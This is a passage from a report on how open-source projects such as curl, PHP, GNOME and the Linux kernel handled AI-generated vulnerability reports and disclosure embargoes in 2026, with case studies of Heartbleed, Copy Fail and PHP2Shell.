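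Such rules address a weakness of AI tools. On November 5, 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. The service had rated 44 low and one medium. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all low. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backward, so its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described. The tool found mistakes in the code but could not distinguish vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. curl's team had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of these findings might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

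No project has published before-and-after counts showing whether a policy reduces the number of unsuitable reports. PHP's team had plenty to reject, but the 106 reports it closed include duplicates and failed reproductions, which Daubois does not count separately. A policy clearly shortens the argument over a rejected report, but it can also be too strict. The kernel's developers ask reporters who are unsure to write privately anyway, because they would rather check a borderline case than miss a real vulnerability.

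Requiring a reproducer was a good defense against invented reports, since a crash that never happened cannot be reproduced, but it is a weaker filter now. Stenberg wrote that AI tools can often write a reproducer in a prompt or two, and all 45 of the findings in November came with one. A reproducer can prove that the software misbehaves without proving that an attacker would gain anything. CNCF has also seen demonstrations that copy a piece of the project's code into a separate program and attack the copy. The requirement is still worth keeping because the team needs a working test to confirm a fix, and must write one itself if the reporter doesn't. PHP's team finds that ruling out a report whose crash does not reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug.

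Some organizers also ask for a patch, and Akrites requires one from anybody who wants its help. The patches that came with curl's November findings were occasionally almost right, but more often a maintainer had to study the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still unresolved when Stenberg described the episode.

### Ending rewards and taking breaks

curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws, on February 1, 2026, after the flood of worthless reports in 2025. Later that month, curl's founder reported in *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) that submissions had dropped substantially. He could not say why, because curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and the move may have confused people.

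The drop didn't last, and by April curl was receiving reports at about double the 2025 rate, without paying anybody. The reports were also much better, but ending the bounty probably wasn't the main cause. The kernel's list went from slop to mostly correct reports at about the same time, which points to better AI models. Removing the reward may have discouraged people who were only after money, but it has not been shown to reduce the work for long.

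The curl team's move to GitHub failed because of practical problems with triage. The team could not write comments hidden from the reporter, label reports for its statistics, or publish the ones it had rejected. GitHub also emailed the full text of each report, which could leak it. Stenberg had ruled out handling reports by email because it is hard to see which cases are still open. The team returned to HackerOne on March 1.

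Curl accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. One arrived anyway, at Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. The maintainers caught up on long-delayed work and felt much better, and Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He did not know whether attackers had benefited but would have been surprised if they had. The pause did not reduce the number of reports in the long run, since by October he was again describing maintainers at their limit. A report like September's, which led curl to bring its release forward, would also have had to wait during such a month. The pause makes more sense as a way to keep volunteers from quitting, which may be worth the risk for a project that depends on a handful of them.

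### Sorting with AI, deciding by hand

PHP's team uses a restricted OpenAI security model, Daybreak Red, to follow a reporter's demonstration through PHP's code and check whether the claimed impact holds up. The model also groups reports that have the same cause and suggests which to read first. A person still makes every decision, sets the severity, and writes or reviews each patch. The team sends a reporter an analysis only after a person has tried to reproduce it. CNCF recommends a similar two-step procedure, in which an AI model quickly compares each report with the threat model to weed out weak ones, and the rest get a full reproduction.

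This division of work lets a machine sort all 70 reports without using up the team's 30 places. Putting the wrong report first wastes about an hour of the team's time, but an urgent report put last may go unnoticed for months. Human review doesn't prevent this, because nobody has reached the report yet. A team could guard against it by reading a random sample from the bottom of the queue. Daubois does not report how often the model's ordering was wrong, so PHP's experience shows that the method is workable but not how safe it is.

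Outside organizations can sort reports before they reach a project. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. This spared maintainers a great deal of reading, but it may also have discarded real flaws, and the 99 reports alone are not enough to tell whether it did.

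Outside checking is limited because outside reviewers and maintainers may disagree on which findings count. The firms that Anthropic hired confirmed that 94.2% of the findings they reviewed were real, whereas curl accepted 11% of its November batch. The two rates cover different findings, and Anthropic's includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. A maintainer who knows only the 94.2% figure would still have to read every report to learn which ones matter for the project.

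Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the Go programming language, taught new members that they owed every reporter a prompt answer, because reporters were offering rare insight and keeping it secret until users were safe. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that anyone can now get similar findings from an AI model, and that reading a stranger's report is about as productive as reading the model's raw output. He concludes that projects might do better to run the models themselves.

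Valsorda is right that the insight is less rare, but curl's experience is a reason not to neglect the inbox. Its maintainers were already using AI to analyze their code, and an outsider still reported the worst flaw in years. Valsorda also makes an exception for reporters a team already trusts. A small project could apply that exception by reading reports from people it knows first, although most of curl's reports come from first-time reporters.

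### Issuing one's own CVE numbers

PHP has assigned its own CVE numbers since 2019, so its team can publish an advisory as soon as the fix is ready. curl gets a number with a single automated request. Projects that can't assign their own numbers can request them through GitHub, where reviews took weeks for some reports in 2026, according to Daubois.

The right to issue its own CVE numbers also lets a project refuse to assign one. Stenberg argues that every CVE creates work for security teams around the world, because curl runs on something like thirty billion devices, so a number for a flaw that could never cause harm wastes their time. Since curl began issuing its own numbers, it had published 57 and won the one formal dispute it faced. But before the July pause, curl learned that the rules also require it to respond within 72 hours to certain critical flaws. Stenberg replied that the project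 could ignore them and that, in the worst case, the organization above it in the CVE system could assign a number in an emergency, though nobody needed one that month.

A team that issues its own CVE numbers can save weeks between finishing a fix and announcing it. But because the team assigns the number after confirming the flaw, this doesn't shorten the time a new report waits to be read.

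## Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready

Once a security team has confirmed a serious flaw, it must decide who else may know about it before the fix comes out. An embargo lets the people who package the software prepare their own updates before attackers learn about the flaw. This protects users only as long as nobody outside the embargo finds the same flaw, and in 2026 many maintainers stopped assuming that would be the case.

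### Who hears first

The security team and the maintainers who write the patch learn of the flaw first. The distributions get notice a few days before the release, and the public learns of it last.

Linux distributions can get this notice through linux-distros, a private mailing list run by the security project Openwall. Openwall publishes the rules in *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. To join, a distribution needs at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within ten days of a flaw's publication, and someone already trusted in the field must vouch for its representative. Members may share what they learn only with colleagues who need it to prepare the fix. They may not tell customers about the flaw or send them the fix early, even without explaining it. A member who leaks must tell the reporter and the list at once.

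Anyone who reports a flaw to the list must propose a publication date no more than 14 days away. Openwall prefers less than seven days and considers one day a reasonable minimum. When the flaw becomes public, the reporter must describe it on the public oss-security mailing list in enough detail for non-members to fix it too. The reporter may hold back a working exploit at that point, but Openwall suggests publishing it within 30 days.

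Solar Designer (2012), the pseudonymous owner of the list, explained in *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format* that a strict 14-day limit had begun to fail because of the day of the week on which some flaws were due to become public. Solar Designer therefore allowed up to 19 days for flaws reported on a Thursday or Friday, so that publication could move to a Monday or Tuesday. The current rules no longer include that extension.

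Most embargoes on the list are much shorter than the limit. Openwall (2026) counted 139 reports from January to October 2026, with a median of 6.73 days between the private notice and the public announcement. Openwall's earlier totals for all of 2025 were 79 reports and a median of 6.99 days. Reports per month more than doubled, but the typical embargo stayed about a week long. These figures don't include the time before the notice, when only the reporter and the project knew.

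Projects also choose different notice periods within the limit. Stanley (2023) wrote that OpenStack, software for running cloud services, generally told the list no more than five business days ahead. In 2026 its notices often came 12 to 14 days ahead.

### The dispute over the 14 days

According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel's security team may delay publishing a fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, from when a sound fix exists. The limit on the linux-distros mailing list instead starts with the first message to the list, whether or not anyone has written a fix.

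If a fix takes 20 days to write, a reporter who tells both the kernel's developers and the linux-distros list on day 0 has to publish by day 14, six days before the fix is ready. If the reporter waits until day 20 to tell the list and then allows seven days, the flaw becomes public on day 27 with the distributions' updates ready. The kernel's developers therefore ask reporters not to write to linux-distros until the maintainers have accepted a fix, and Openwall now gives the same instruction.

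The two groups also disagreed about when a flaw becomes public. Kernel developers usually post a fix publicly without saying that it concerns security, then expect everyone who knows to stay silent while the fix reaches the various kernel versions. Under Openwall's rule, a flaw became public when its fix did. *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel* (Solar Designer, 2022) describes a case from February 2022 in which a reporter objected to the list's rules, but a kernel maintainer sent the reporter there anyway because the maintainer expected members not to enforce them.

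Solar Designer considered several options, from permitting secrecy about flaws whose fixes were already public to closing the list after 11 years, and liked none of them. If distributions had to hold back updates while a fix was public, attackers could study the fix while most Linux users had no protection. Openwall nevertheless made exceptions for the kernel and for curl flaws of low and medium severity.

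The 14-day limit on embargoes remained. *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (Solar Designer, 2023), posted in August 2023, quotes Johannes Segitz of the Linux company SUSE, who called the limit the major problem with the list. He said people worked around it by spreading the information beforehand and telling the list late. Solar Designer conceded the same month that 14 days might not always be enough, especially for processor flaws, which affect several operating systems whose makers are used to longer deadlines. A longer limit might bring some of these reports back to the list, but it would also give every recipient more time to leak them. Since the median embargo is under seven days, most reporters evidently don't need the extra time.

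### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and secret encryption keys. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable. OpenSSL releases had contained the flaw since March 14, 2012, and two groups independently found it within about two weeks of each other in the spring of 2014.

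Neel Mehta of Google found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL on or before March 21, the day Google patched its own servers. CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites, patched on March 31. Google told the OpenSSL team on April 1 and said it had already told some infrastructure providers under embargo.

On the morning of April 3, Finnish time, the security company Codenomicon found the same flaw while adding features to its testing tools. It reported the flaw that afternoon to Finland's national cyber security center, NCSC-FI. Jussi Eronen (2014) of NCSC-FI said in the oss-security thread *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* that the center spent a few hours reproducing the problem and a couple of days preparing a technical report. Akamai, another company that delivers websites, patched on April 4.

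OpenSSL planned to release the fix on April 9. Early on April 7, Red Hat told the distributions' private list that something was coming and offered details on request. That afternoon NCSC-FI told OpenSSL that Codenomicon had also found the flaw, and within a few hours OpenSSL released the fix, two days early. Seifried (2014), of Red Hat's security team, suspected OpenSSL had reasoned that if two groups had found the flaw, attackers probably had too.

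Some organizations had a week to prepare for the disclosure of Heartbleed, and others had no warning. Red Hat, SUSE, Debian, FreeBSD and ALT Linux learned of the flaw less than a day before publication. Ubuntu, Gentoo, Cisco, Juniper, Yahoo and Amazon's cloud business learned of it when everyone else did, according to the Illawarra Mercury's *google selfish over heartbleed security bug disclosure*. Some of Yahoo's services stayed vulnerable for up to 48 hours.

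Nobody publicly admitted to telling CloudFlare. Danen (2014), also of Red Hat, wrote that OpenSSL had not done so. Eronen wrote that Codenomicon had told only the center, which had told only OpenSSL. The newspaper thought somebody at Google was the likely source, but Google declined to comment.

Debian's Perez (2014), who compiled an hour-by-hour timeline of that day, complained that people close to Google, OpenSSL and Red Hat had known early but coordinated nothing. Eronen thought OpenSSL should have kept the flaw secret after the second report so that more websites could patch first, though he accepted that telling more people made a leak more likely. Patrick Gray, who hosts a security podcast, said that groups with advance notice "always leak like sieves".

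Later evidence slightly favors Eronen. Durumeric and colleagues searched traffic recorded at four sites and found no attacks from before the announcement, but they found attempts from almost 700 sources afterward, the first within 24 hours. Traffic from four sites can't rule out earlier attacks by a careful attacker, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had information suggesting one possible attack months earlier. OpenSSL had no such recordings to consult on April 7, so its decision to publish was reasonable. The worse mistake was that the distributions heard nothing for the first five days after Google's report. If they had known on April 3, early publication would have caused them much less trouble.

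OpenSSL handled its next serious flaws better. On June 2, 2014, it told the distributions that a release was coming on June 5 and sent the patches to those that asked. A timeline reproduced in *OpenSSL seven security fixes* (Solar Designer, 2014) shows that Red Hat found a problem with the patch that afternoon. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, found another three hours later, and OpenSSL sent out a corrected patch within 80 minutes. The advance notice kept two mistakes out of a release that much of the internet would install. The distributions found both within ten hours of the first message, which supports giving them a day or two of notice but not two weeks.

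### Copy Fail

Copy Fail was a flaw in the Linux kernel that let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Xint, which makes a tool for finding flaws in code, reported it to the kernel's security team on March 23, 2026. The fix entered the main version of the kernel on April 1, but major distributions were unprepared when Xint published a detailed account and a working exploit on April 29.

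For 28 days, anyone could read the fix, but only a few people knew how much it mattered. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, James (2026), who works on the Gentoo distribution, collected evidence that the kernel team had known its importance from the start. Brian Pak of Xint wrote that the original report had included a fully working exploit. On March 27, a message on a public kernel mailing list had also mentioned the kind of exposure involved.

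The distributions did get one official signal on April 25, when the kernel's developers published a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 for Copy Fail. Solar Designer counted 168 flaws that they had scored that day, from 7.1 to 9.8, so a packager who started with the highest scores would have reached Copy Fail late. The developers did not mention in their explanation of the score that an easy exploit existed.

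Solar Designer asked the kernel team to warn linux-distros directly about such flaws, about a week before publication. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer who signs his messages Greg KH, refused. In *CVE-2026-31431*, Greg KH (2026) wrote that the team may not notify anyone ahead of time, because it would then have to tell everyone about everything, and that this was the only policy legal and government agencies had agreed to. He added that the people who assign the scores could not know that an exploit was about to appear, since researchers have no duty to warn them. His standing advice is to install the latest kernel release, which contains every known fix. In a later message, Greg KH (2026) said that the security team's role ends once a fix is in the main kernel.

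The kernel team fixed the flaw quickly, in nine days. But many users run a distribution's older kernel, and somebody has to backport the fix to it. A packager facing 168 flaws with high scores needs to know which one to fix first. Xint knew how easy the flaw was to exploit and when the exploit would come out, and could have written to linux-distros once the fix existed. Pak said that Xint learned only afterward that the kernel team doesn't pass such details downstream. The kernel documentation tells reporters about the list, but mostly to warn them against writing to it too soon. An automatic reminder about the list, sent to every reporter when a serious fix is accepted, would take little work and would not require the kernel team to notify distributions itself.

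The next embargo failed in a different way, when an outsider recognized what a public patch was for and announced it. Hyunwoo Kim, a security researcher, had seen that the fixes for Copy Fail were insufficient and posted a further patch in public without explaining its importance. Nine hours after Kim reported the flaw, another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, reported it independently. On May 7 linux-distros received notice of the flaw, now called Dirty Frag, with a request for five days of secrecy, but the embargo lasted just under four hours. A week later, an embargo on another kernel flaw, due to last until May 20, ended after less than three and a half hours.

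### The argument over secrecy in 2026

On April 28, the day before Xint's announcement, Jeremy Stanley, who helps coordinate vulnerability reports for OpenStack, asked on oss-security whether embargoes still had a point. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) worried that people using similar large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, would find the same flaws, and that companies would train LLMs on what maintainers typed into them while working on a secret fix. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find whatever a researcher had found with an LLM, and to stop handling such reports in private.

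Jacob Bachmeyer agreed. He argued that a flaw found with a model is in effect already public, because the model will give a similar result to anyone who asks a similar question. Tarreau, the kernel maintainer whose reply Obenour (2026) quotes, had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier. "Embargoes now play against security", he wrote, because users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. He had started removing unneeded details from the descriptions of his fixes, then accepting and releasing them. He did not think the quality of the model mattered much, since an attacker could run a small one several times.

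In the same discussion, Lucas Holt of MidnightBSD, a small volunteer operating system, argued that just because an AI model could find a flaw doesn't mean anybody is looking for it, since people mostly scan large and popular projects (Holt, 2026). His release process takes a few hours, on top of writing and testing the fix, and he has a day job, so he can't do any of it during working hours. He didn't expect 90 days of secrecy, but "a few would be nice". He also asked anyone who goes public with a flaw to include a possible patch.

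Holt's point is strongest for the flaws that interest attackers least, such as those in a small project with few users. It's weaker for a small library that large programs depend on, because attackers have a reason to search it for flaws even if only one person maintains it.

The next day Stanley gave a more practical reason for openness: OpenStack's team was handling so many private reports, under a 90-day maximum, that embargoes were breaking by accident. Working in public would let more of the community help. His colleagues gave three reasons to keep the existing system. First, some business contracts for AI services promise not to train the model on a customer's text. Second, new data was taking roughly six months to reach public models, far longer than any OpenStack embargo. Third, running the models was slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find a flaw with one was like saying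 that anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money. The six-month delay is the best answer to the fear of leaks through training, but it doesn't help against someone who runs the same search on the same code. Stanley decided for the time being to avoid embargoes unless necessary and to be careful about using AI services on secret fixes.

Douglas Bagnall works on Samba, which lets Linux and Windows computers share files. Bagnall (2026) agreed that duplicates were common, estimating that more than one person reported "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs. But he saw an argument for coordinating fixes, because LLMs make it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement. If one distribution ships the fix on Monday and another on Friday, attackers can use the Monday patch against the second distribution's users for four days. He thought the right process might depend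 on how people install the software. Some engineers seem to spend all their working time planning OpenStack upgrades, while curl updates automatically on their own computers.

Tarreau's objection applies to the weeks in which a flaw has no released fix, while Bagnall's concern begins when the fix becomes public. A project can accept both arguments by writing the fix as fast as it can, then keeping it secret for only the day or two that the distributions need to release it together. This works only if the project keeps the patch private, and Kim's patch was public before the distributions' embargo began.

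### How often two people find the same flaw

When two or more parties find a flaw independently at about the same time, they have made a parallel discovery. How long a project can safely keep a secret depends on how often this happens, and a simple model gives a first estimate. Suppose that on any day there is a small chance *r* that somebody outside the embargo finds the flaw, and that this chance is the same every day. The probability that somebody finds it within *T* days is then

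P = 1 − exp(−rT)

where exp(−rT) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −rT. It gives the chance that nobody finds the flaw in all that time.

Bagnall did not say over what period Samba received its duplicate reports. If it was 90 days, the traditional deadline for disclosure, then 1 − exp(−90*r*) = 1/3 and *r* is about 0.0045 per day. Over seven days, P = 1 − exp(−0.0045 × 7), or about 3%. If the same third of flaws turned up again within 14 days, *r* would be about 0.029 and the risks much higher.

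| Length of embargo | Chance of rediscovery if a third recur within 90 days | Chance of rediscovery if a third recur within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.4% | 3% |
| 7 days | 3% | 18% |
| 14 days | 6% | 33% |
| 30 days | 13% | 58% |
| 90 days | 33% | 93% |

Under the 90-day assumption, a week of secrecy is worth the risk. A team that needs seven days to write and test a fix runs a 3% risk that somebody else finds the flaw first, and that person may report it rather than exploit it. If the team publishes immediately, every attacker can know about the flaw for all seven days. Immediate publication would be better only if outside help shortened those seven days to a few hours.

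A small risk per flaw adds up when a project keeps many flaws secret at once. In October 2026 curl told linux-distros about 24 flaws five days before its release. At the lower rate of 0.0045 per flaw per day, the chance that somebody outside found at least one of them during those five days was 1 − exp(−0.0045 × 5 × 24), or about 42%. That risk doesn't matter much when most of the flaws are minor, but it is a reason to release a serious fix without waiting for the rest.

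The model probably underestimates the risk because it counts only people who report what they find. If an equal number of attackers found flaws and kept quiet, *r* would double and the seven-day risk would be 6%. Samba's figure is one maintainer's rough estimate, and a small program that nobody scans could have a much lower rate.

The assumption that the chance of rediscovery is the same every day is even less certain. Heartbleed went unreported for two years before two groups found it within about two weeks of each other, and kernel developers often get reports of the same bug from several people on the same day. A new AI model may lead many researchers to the same flaw at once. Suppose other people rediscover 33 of 100 flaws within 90 days, 20 of them on the first day. Even a one-day embargo would then leave a 20% risk of rediscovery, and shortening an embargo from 90 days to seven would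 help less than the model predicts. Maintainers at Samba and the kernel could test the assumption by publishing the dates of their duplicate reports.

Openwall's records are another partial check. Of the 139 embargoes on its lists from January to October 2026, at least five ended before the agreed date, including those for Dirty Frag and PHP's emergency release, which came out a day early. As far as the public could tell, most secrets lasted until the planned day, but the records can't be used to count attackers who knew about a flaw and said nothing.

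### The kernel's rule for bugs found with AI

In May 2026 the kernel's developers added Bachmeyer's view to their rules. Reporters should now treat bugs found with AI as public, and may send them to an open mailing list. The stated reason is that such bugs are often reported more than once. Tarreau proposed the addition on May 8 as part of his changes to the security instructions, and credited the idea to Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman. Greg KH (2026) approved the wording, and the kernel's documentation maintainer accepted the changes on May 12.

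Bugs found with AI no longer qualify for the seven-day delay that distributions could use to prepare, because the kernel treats them as publicly known and releases fixes for publicly known bugs immediately. Reporters must still keep the reproducer private and should only mention that they have one, so that maintainers can ask for it. The developers also still want borderline cases reported privately.

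Withholding the reproducer probably gains little time. Mythos Preview turned some published fixes into working attacks in hours, and Madhavapeddy's experiment with cohttp needed only a vague description of the flaw. A public report that names the file and the mistake gives an attacker more information than that, and it may appear before any fix exists. Public reporting also lets more developers work on the fix and saves the time spent keeping the flaw secret. These benefits outweigh the risk for the ordinary bugs that make up most of the reports, but publicly reporting a flaw like Copy Fail could leave machines exposed while volunteers are still writing the patch.

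The rule also depends on how someone found the bug, which maintainers often can't tell and which has little to do with how dangerous the bug is. Serious kernel flaws have continued to go through private channels. From June to October 2026, linux-distros received ten notices about the Linux kernel, with embargoes of about two to seven days. Openwall doesn't record which of those flaws were found with AI, but it seems unlikely that none were, so reporters and developers may be applying the rule mainly to lesser bugs.

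GNOME, which makes a graphical desktop for Linux, considered the kernel's approach but chose a deadline instead. In July, GNOME (2026) announced that it would make reports public after 30 days instead of 90, starting with those received on August 1. The new deadline applied no matter how people had found the flaws. By then, nearly all reporters had used AI, though reporters rarely disclose this. On GNOME's security tracker, the kernel's rule was described as "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers, who might feel pressed to fix a flaw urgently.

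The 30-day limit was based on how GNOME's maintainers behaved. They usually fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or never fixed it. A 90-day deadline therefore gave the prompt maintainers time they didn't use and kept the neglected flaws secret for two extra months. Once such a flaw was public and had a CVE number, other contributors sometimes repaired it. A project's own record of fixes is a better basis for a time limit than industry custom, and other projects could use theirs the same way.

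Someone still has to enforce the deadline. One person, with Red Hat's support, had tracked GNOME's security reports since November 2020 on a wiki page updated by hand. In the same July announcement, that person said they planned to stop taking new reports on November 1, and no one had yet volunteered to take over.

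## Choosing a fix by consensus: the PHP case

A deadline like GNOME's limits how long a flaw stays secret, but it does not help a team choose between repairs. In 2024 one of PHP's developers saw the first signs of a serious flaw, and PHP's security team then spent months unable to agree on a fix. In August 2026 outside researchers showed that a stranger could use the flaw to take over a web server, and PHP's developers finished a repair in under ten weeks. This flaw and a related one became known as PHP2Shell.

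### Three fixes and no agreement

The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, described the history of the flaw in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside audit in years. While fixing one of the audit's findings, a developer under contract to the Foundation noticed another problem. PHP limits how much memory each web request may use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP stopped partway through a task and could leave behind half-built data, which it later treated as complete. Someone worked out how an attacker might exploit this in theory, but nobody found a practical way to do it. Other problems had obvious consequences, so the team dealt with those first.

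The team developed several fixes. One would have changed PHP's behavior in ways that could break existing websites. Another would have given attackers a new way to knock sites offline. A third would have required changes to many extensions, the add-ons that outside programmers write for PHP, and the team saw no way to coordinate all their authors. All three would have caused problems for people outside the team.

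The team worked by consensus, and its members feared the consequences of shipping the wrong fix. The few developers who knew PHP's core well enough to write a fix had many other duties. Work stopped and restarted over months. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed both the way the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, wrote that officials took no action in 2024. That is too harsh if, as the Foundation says, the team developed fixes and kept returning to them. But users did not benefit from that work until October 2026.

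### Ten weeks of work

The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on July 30, 2026, under an OpenAI program called Patch the Planet. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that Calif soon asked for an urgent meeting with Dusch, who works on security for the Foundation. The deadlock ended when the security team saw Calif's small working exploit and everyone agreed that the problem was real. Calif reported the problem on August 11, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake that day. The repair then became the top priority for everyone the Foundation paid to work on security.

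Most of the dates below come from the Foundation and from Daubois (2026), a member of the security team, in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. The date of the first attack attempts comes from Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first reports |
|---|---|---|
| August 11 | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw | 0 |
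| August 24 | Wiz reports further ways to attack it | 13 |
| September 25 | Developers propose a fix | 45 |
| October 17 | First reported attack attempts | 67 |
| October 18 | Developers finish the fix | 68 |
| October 20 | News of the flaws leaks | 70 |
| October 21 | PHP releases the fix, a day early | 71 |
| November 19 | PHP repairs an incomplete fix | 100 |

The finished change touched 390 files. Any part of PHP that allocates memory could hit the limit, so the developers could not patch one spot and instead changed how PHP reacts. It now finishes its current step and then stops the request at a safe point. To keep a request from using ever more memory in the meantime, they added a hard limit, by default twice the ordinary one on most servers, at which PHP ends the process at once. Under standard settings a request can therefore reach 256 megabytes instead of 128, and owners of busy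 servers may have to allow for that. The team accepted this drawback after two years without finding a fix that had none.

Dusch credited three developers, Ilija, Arnaud and Jakub, with the work on PHP's code. He handled communication, and others prepared the release. The PHP project publishes source code, but most people install PHP from Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat or a ready-made Docker image, so the team had to involve the maintainers of all these packages and images early. It also helped coordinate backports for versions that the project no longer supports.

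The embargo lasted 71 days, about ten times the median on Openwall's lists, and at least two more parties found the flaw during it. Wiz found it on August 19, and the security company Chainguard found it on October 16, within hours of hearing from a researcher that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's staff had used a basic prompt to ask an AI model to look for bad vulnerabilities. Like Madhavapeddy's test on cohttp, this suggests that a vague hint is enough to find a flaw with AI, and Chainguard's staff did not know what the flaw was in advance.

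These dates fit badly with a constant daily chance of rediscovery. The rate of 0.0045 a day estimated from Samba's duplicates would give a 93% chance that somebody outside found the flaw between the end of 2024 and August 11, 2026. No such report is known from those 19 months. Then two parties reported the flaw on one day, and a third found it eight days later. The reports clustered partly because Calif was working in OpenAI's own program, so both were examining PHP at the same time. AI models had probably also become good enough to find the flaw. If a team shelves a difficult flaw because nobody has found an attack, several parties may later find one at about the same time.

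### The leak

PHP had planned to release the fix on Thursday, October 22. At about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday, October 20, the two flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online with the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). No technical details were public yet. The Foundation brought its announcement forward and moved the release to Wednesday. At around 20:00 UTC, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies spread.

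Daubois lists other breaches that day, including an anonymous post on the forum Hacker News and a leaked screenshot of Calif's tool. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed the flaws, while noting that "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday at 11am ET".

PHP could have published the fix at 18:00 UTC on Tuesday, but it waited until 14:00 UTC on Wednesday. The distributions were still packaging the fix, and many users would have had no easy way to update. This was a sound choice, because publishing on Tuesday would have let anyone study the fix 20 hours before the packages that most people install were due. Waiting left users exposed only to attackers who already knew the flaw or could work it out from partial information. The risk from those attackers grew after Calif's video, which was a good reason to move the date.

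The leak also spread bad advice. People most often recommended switching off one PHP setting, which helps only with the less serious flaw. None of the write-ups Daubois read mentioned the stopgap that PHP listed first in its advisory on the more serious one. An administrator who followed this advice on Tuesday night could have wrongly believed that the server was safe.

### Chainguard's early release

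Chainguard, which sells ready-made software packages, had received the patch in advance like other distributors. At 07:41 UTC on October 21 it published packages containing the fix, six hours and 19 minutes before the agreed time. The Foundation complained that attackers could study the fix in compiled form while every other PHP user was still waiting for it, and that Chainguard had disregarded weeks of work by many parties.

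On LinkedIn, Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologized for adding to the maintainers' stress but defended the decision. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) compares his account with the Foundation's. Lorenc wrote that his company had needed very little effort to find the flaw and build an exploit, that a lot of information was already public, and that by Tuesday night several other security vendors had confirmed that attackers were using the flaws. He argued that the guidelines for coordinated disclosure allow an early release in that case. He added that he had notified the group right away and had made the packages available to everyone, not only customers.

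Nils Adermann, the Foundation board member who wrote its statement, replied that "there were no confirmed exploits". People in the group's chat channel had reported only that strangers were probing servers and trying to exploit them. He also said that Chainguard had decided without communicating with the PHP team. Neither man specified who received Lorenc's notice or when. Barnes sided with Adermann, arguing that an embargo that ends at the first probe can never last because somebody is always probing.

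Later evidence slightly supports Lorenc's argument. Arghire dates the first attempts to October 17, three days before the leak. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, notes that Amazon saw some exploitation before the embargo ended, and suspects that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Keeping the patch secret for six more hours gave no protection against attackers who already knew about the flaws.

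It did protect against the much larger group who would start from the patch. Chainguard's head start gave that group about as long as Mythos Preview needed to find most of the Windows flaws in the test by Xiao and colleagues, and only people who use Chainguard's packages benefited from it. I think Lorenc decided wrongly, although the damage seems to have been small, since PHP's security team knew of no working public exploit when the release came out.

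The episode also shows how fragile a large embargo is. By Adermann's count, close to 100 vendors were working to this one, and any of them could end it alone, so keeping the secret required the same unanimity that PHP's team had failed to reach over the fix. If each vendor independently had a 1% chance of breaking the embargo early, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

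### A third flaw and an incomplete repair

On October 23 PHP disclosed a third flaw and left its fix for the next routine release, which came out 27 days later, on November 19. Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*, reports that an attack would need an unusual mix of settings and application code, and that the Foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, did not expect this mix to occur in practice. Administrators could protect themselves with a settings change that PHP had recommended two days earlier for the second flaw. A second emergency release in one week would have made every administrator update again for a problem that hardly any of them had.

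PHP announced the November release one day ahead. Paločková (2026), in *Alert*, passed the notice on to Czech universities and research institutions. It warned of critical flaws but said each required non-standard settings or an uncommon setup, so administrators could judge the urgency before the details came out. PHP (2026) marked version 8.5.13 as a security release. The four versions fixed 17 flaws, according to 窓の杜's *「PHP」で17件の脆弱性に対処、認証不要のリモートコード実行につながる“致命的”なものも* (2026). Seven were critical, including one caused by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to SecurityWeek's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

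Dusch had described this danger in October, saying that the same mistake could occur in many places in PHP's code and "if we miss one it's a problem". The October fix left a gap even though developers had worked on it full time and several security firms had examined the flaw. So the members who feared shipping the wrong fix in 2024 had reason to worry. But users needed one more update after 29 days to close the gap, whereas the original flaw had stayed open since 2024 because members could not decide on a fix.

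### Whether the alarm was excessive

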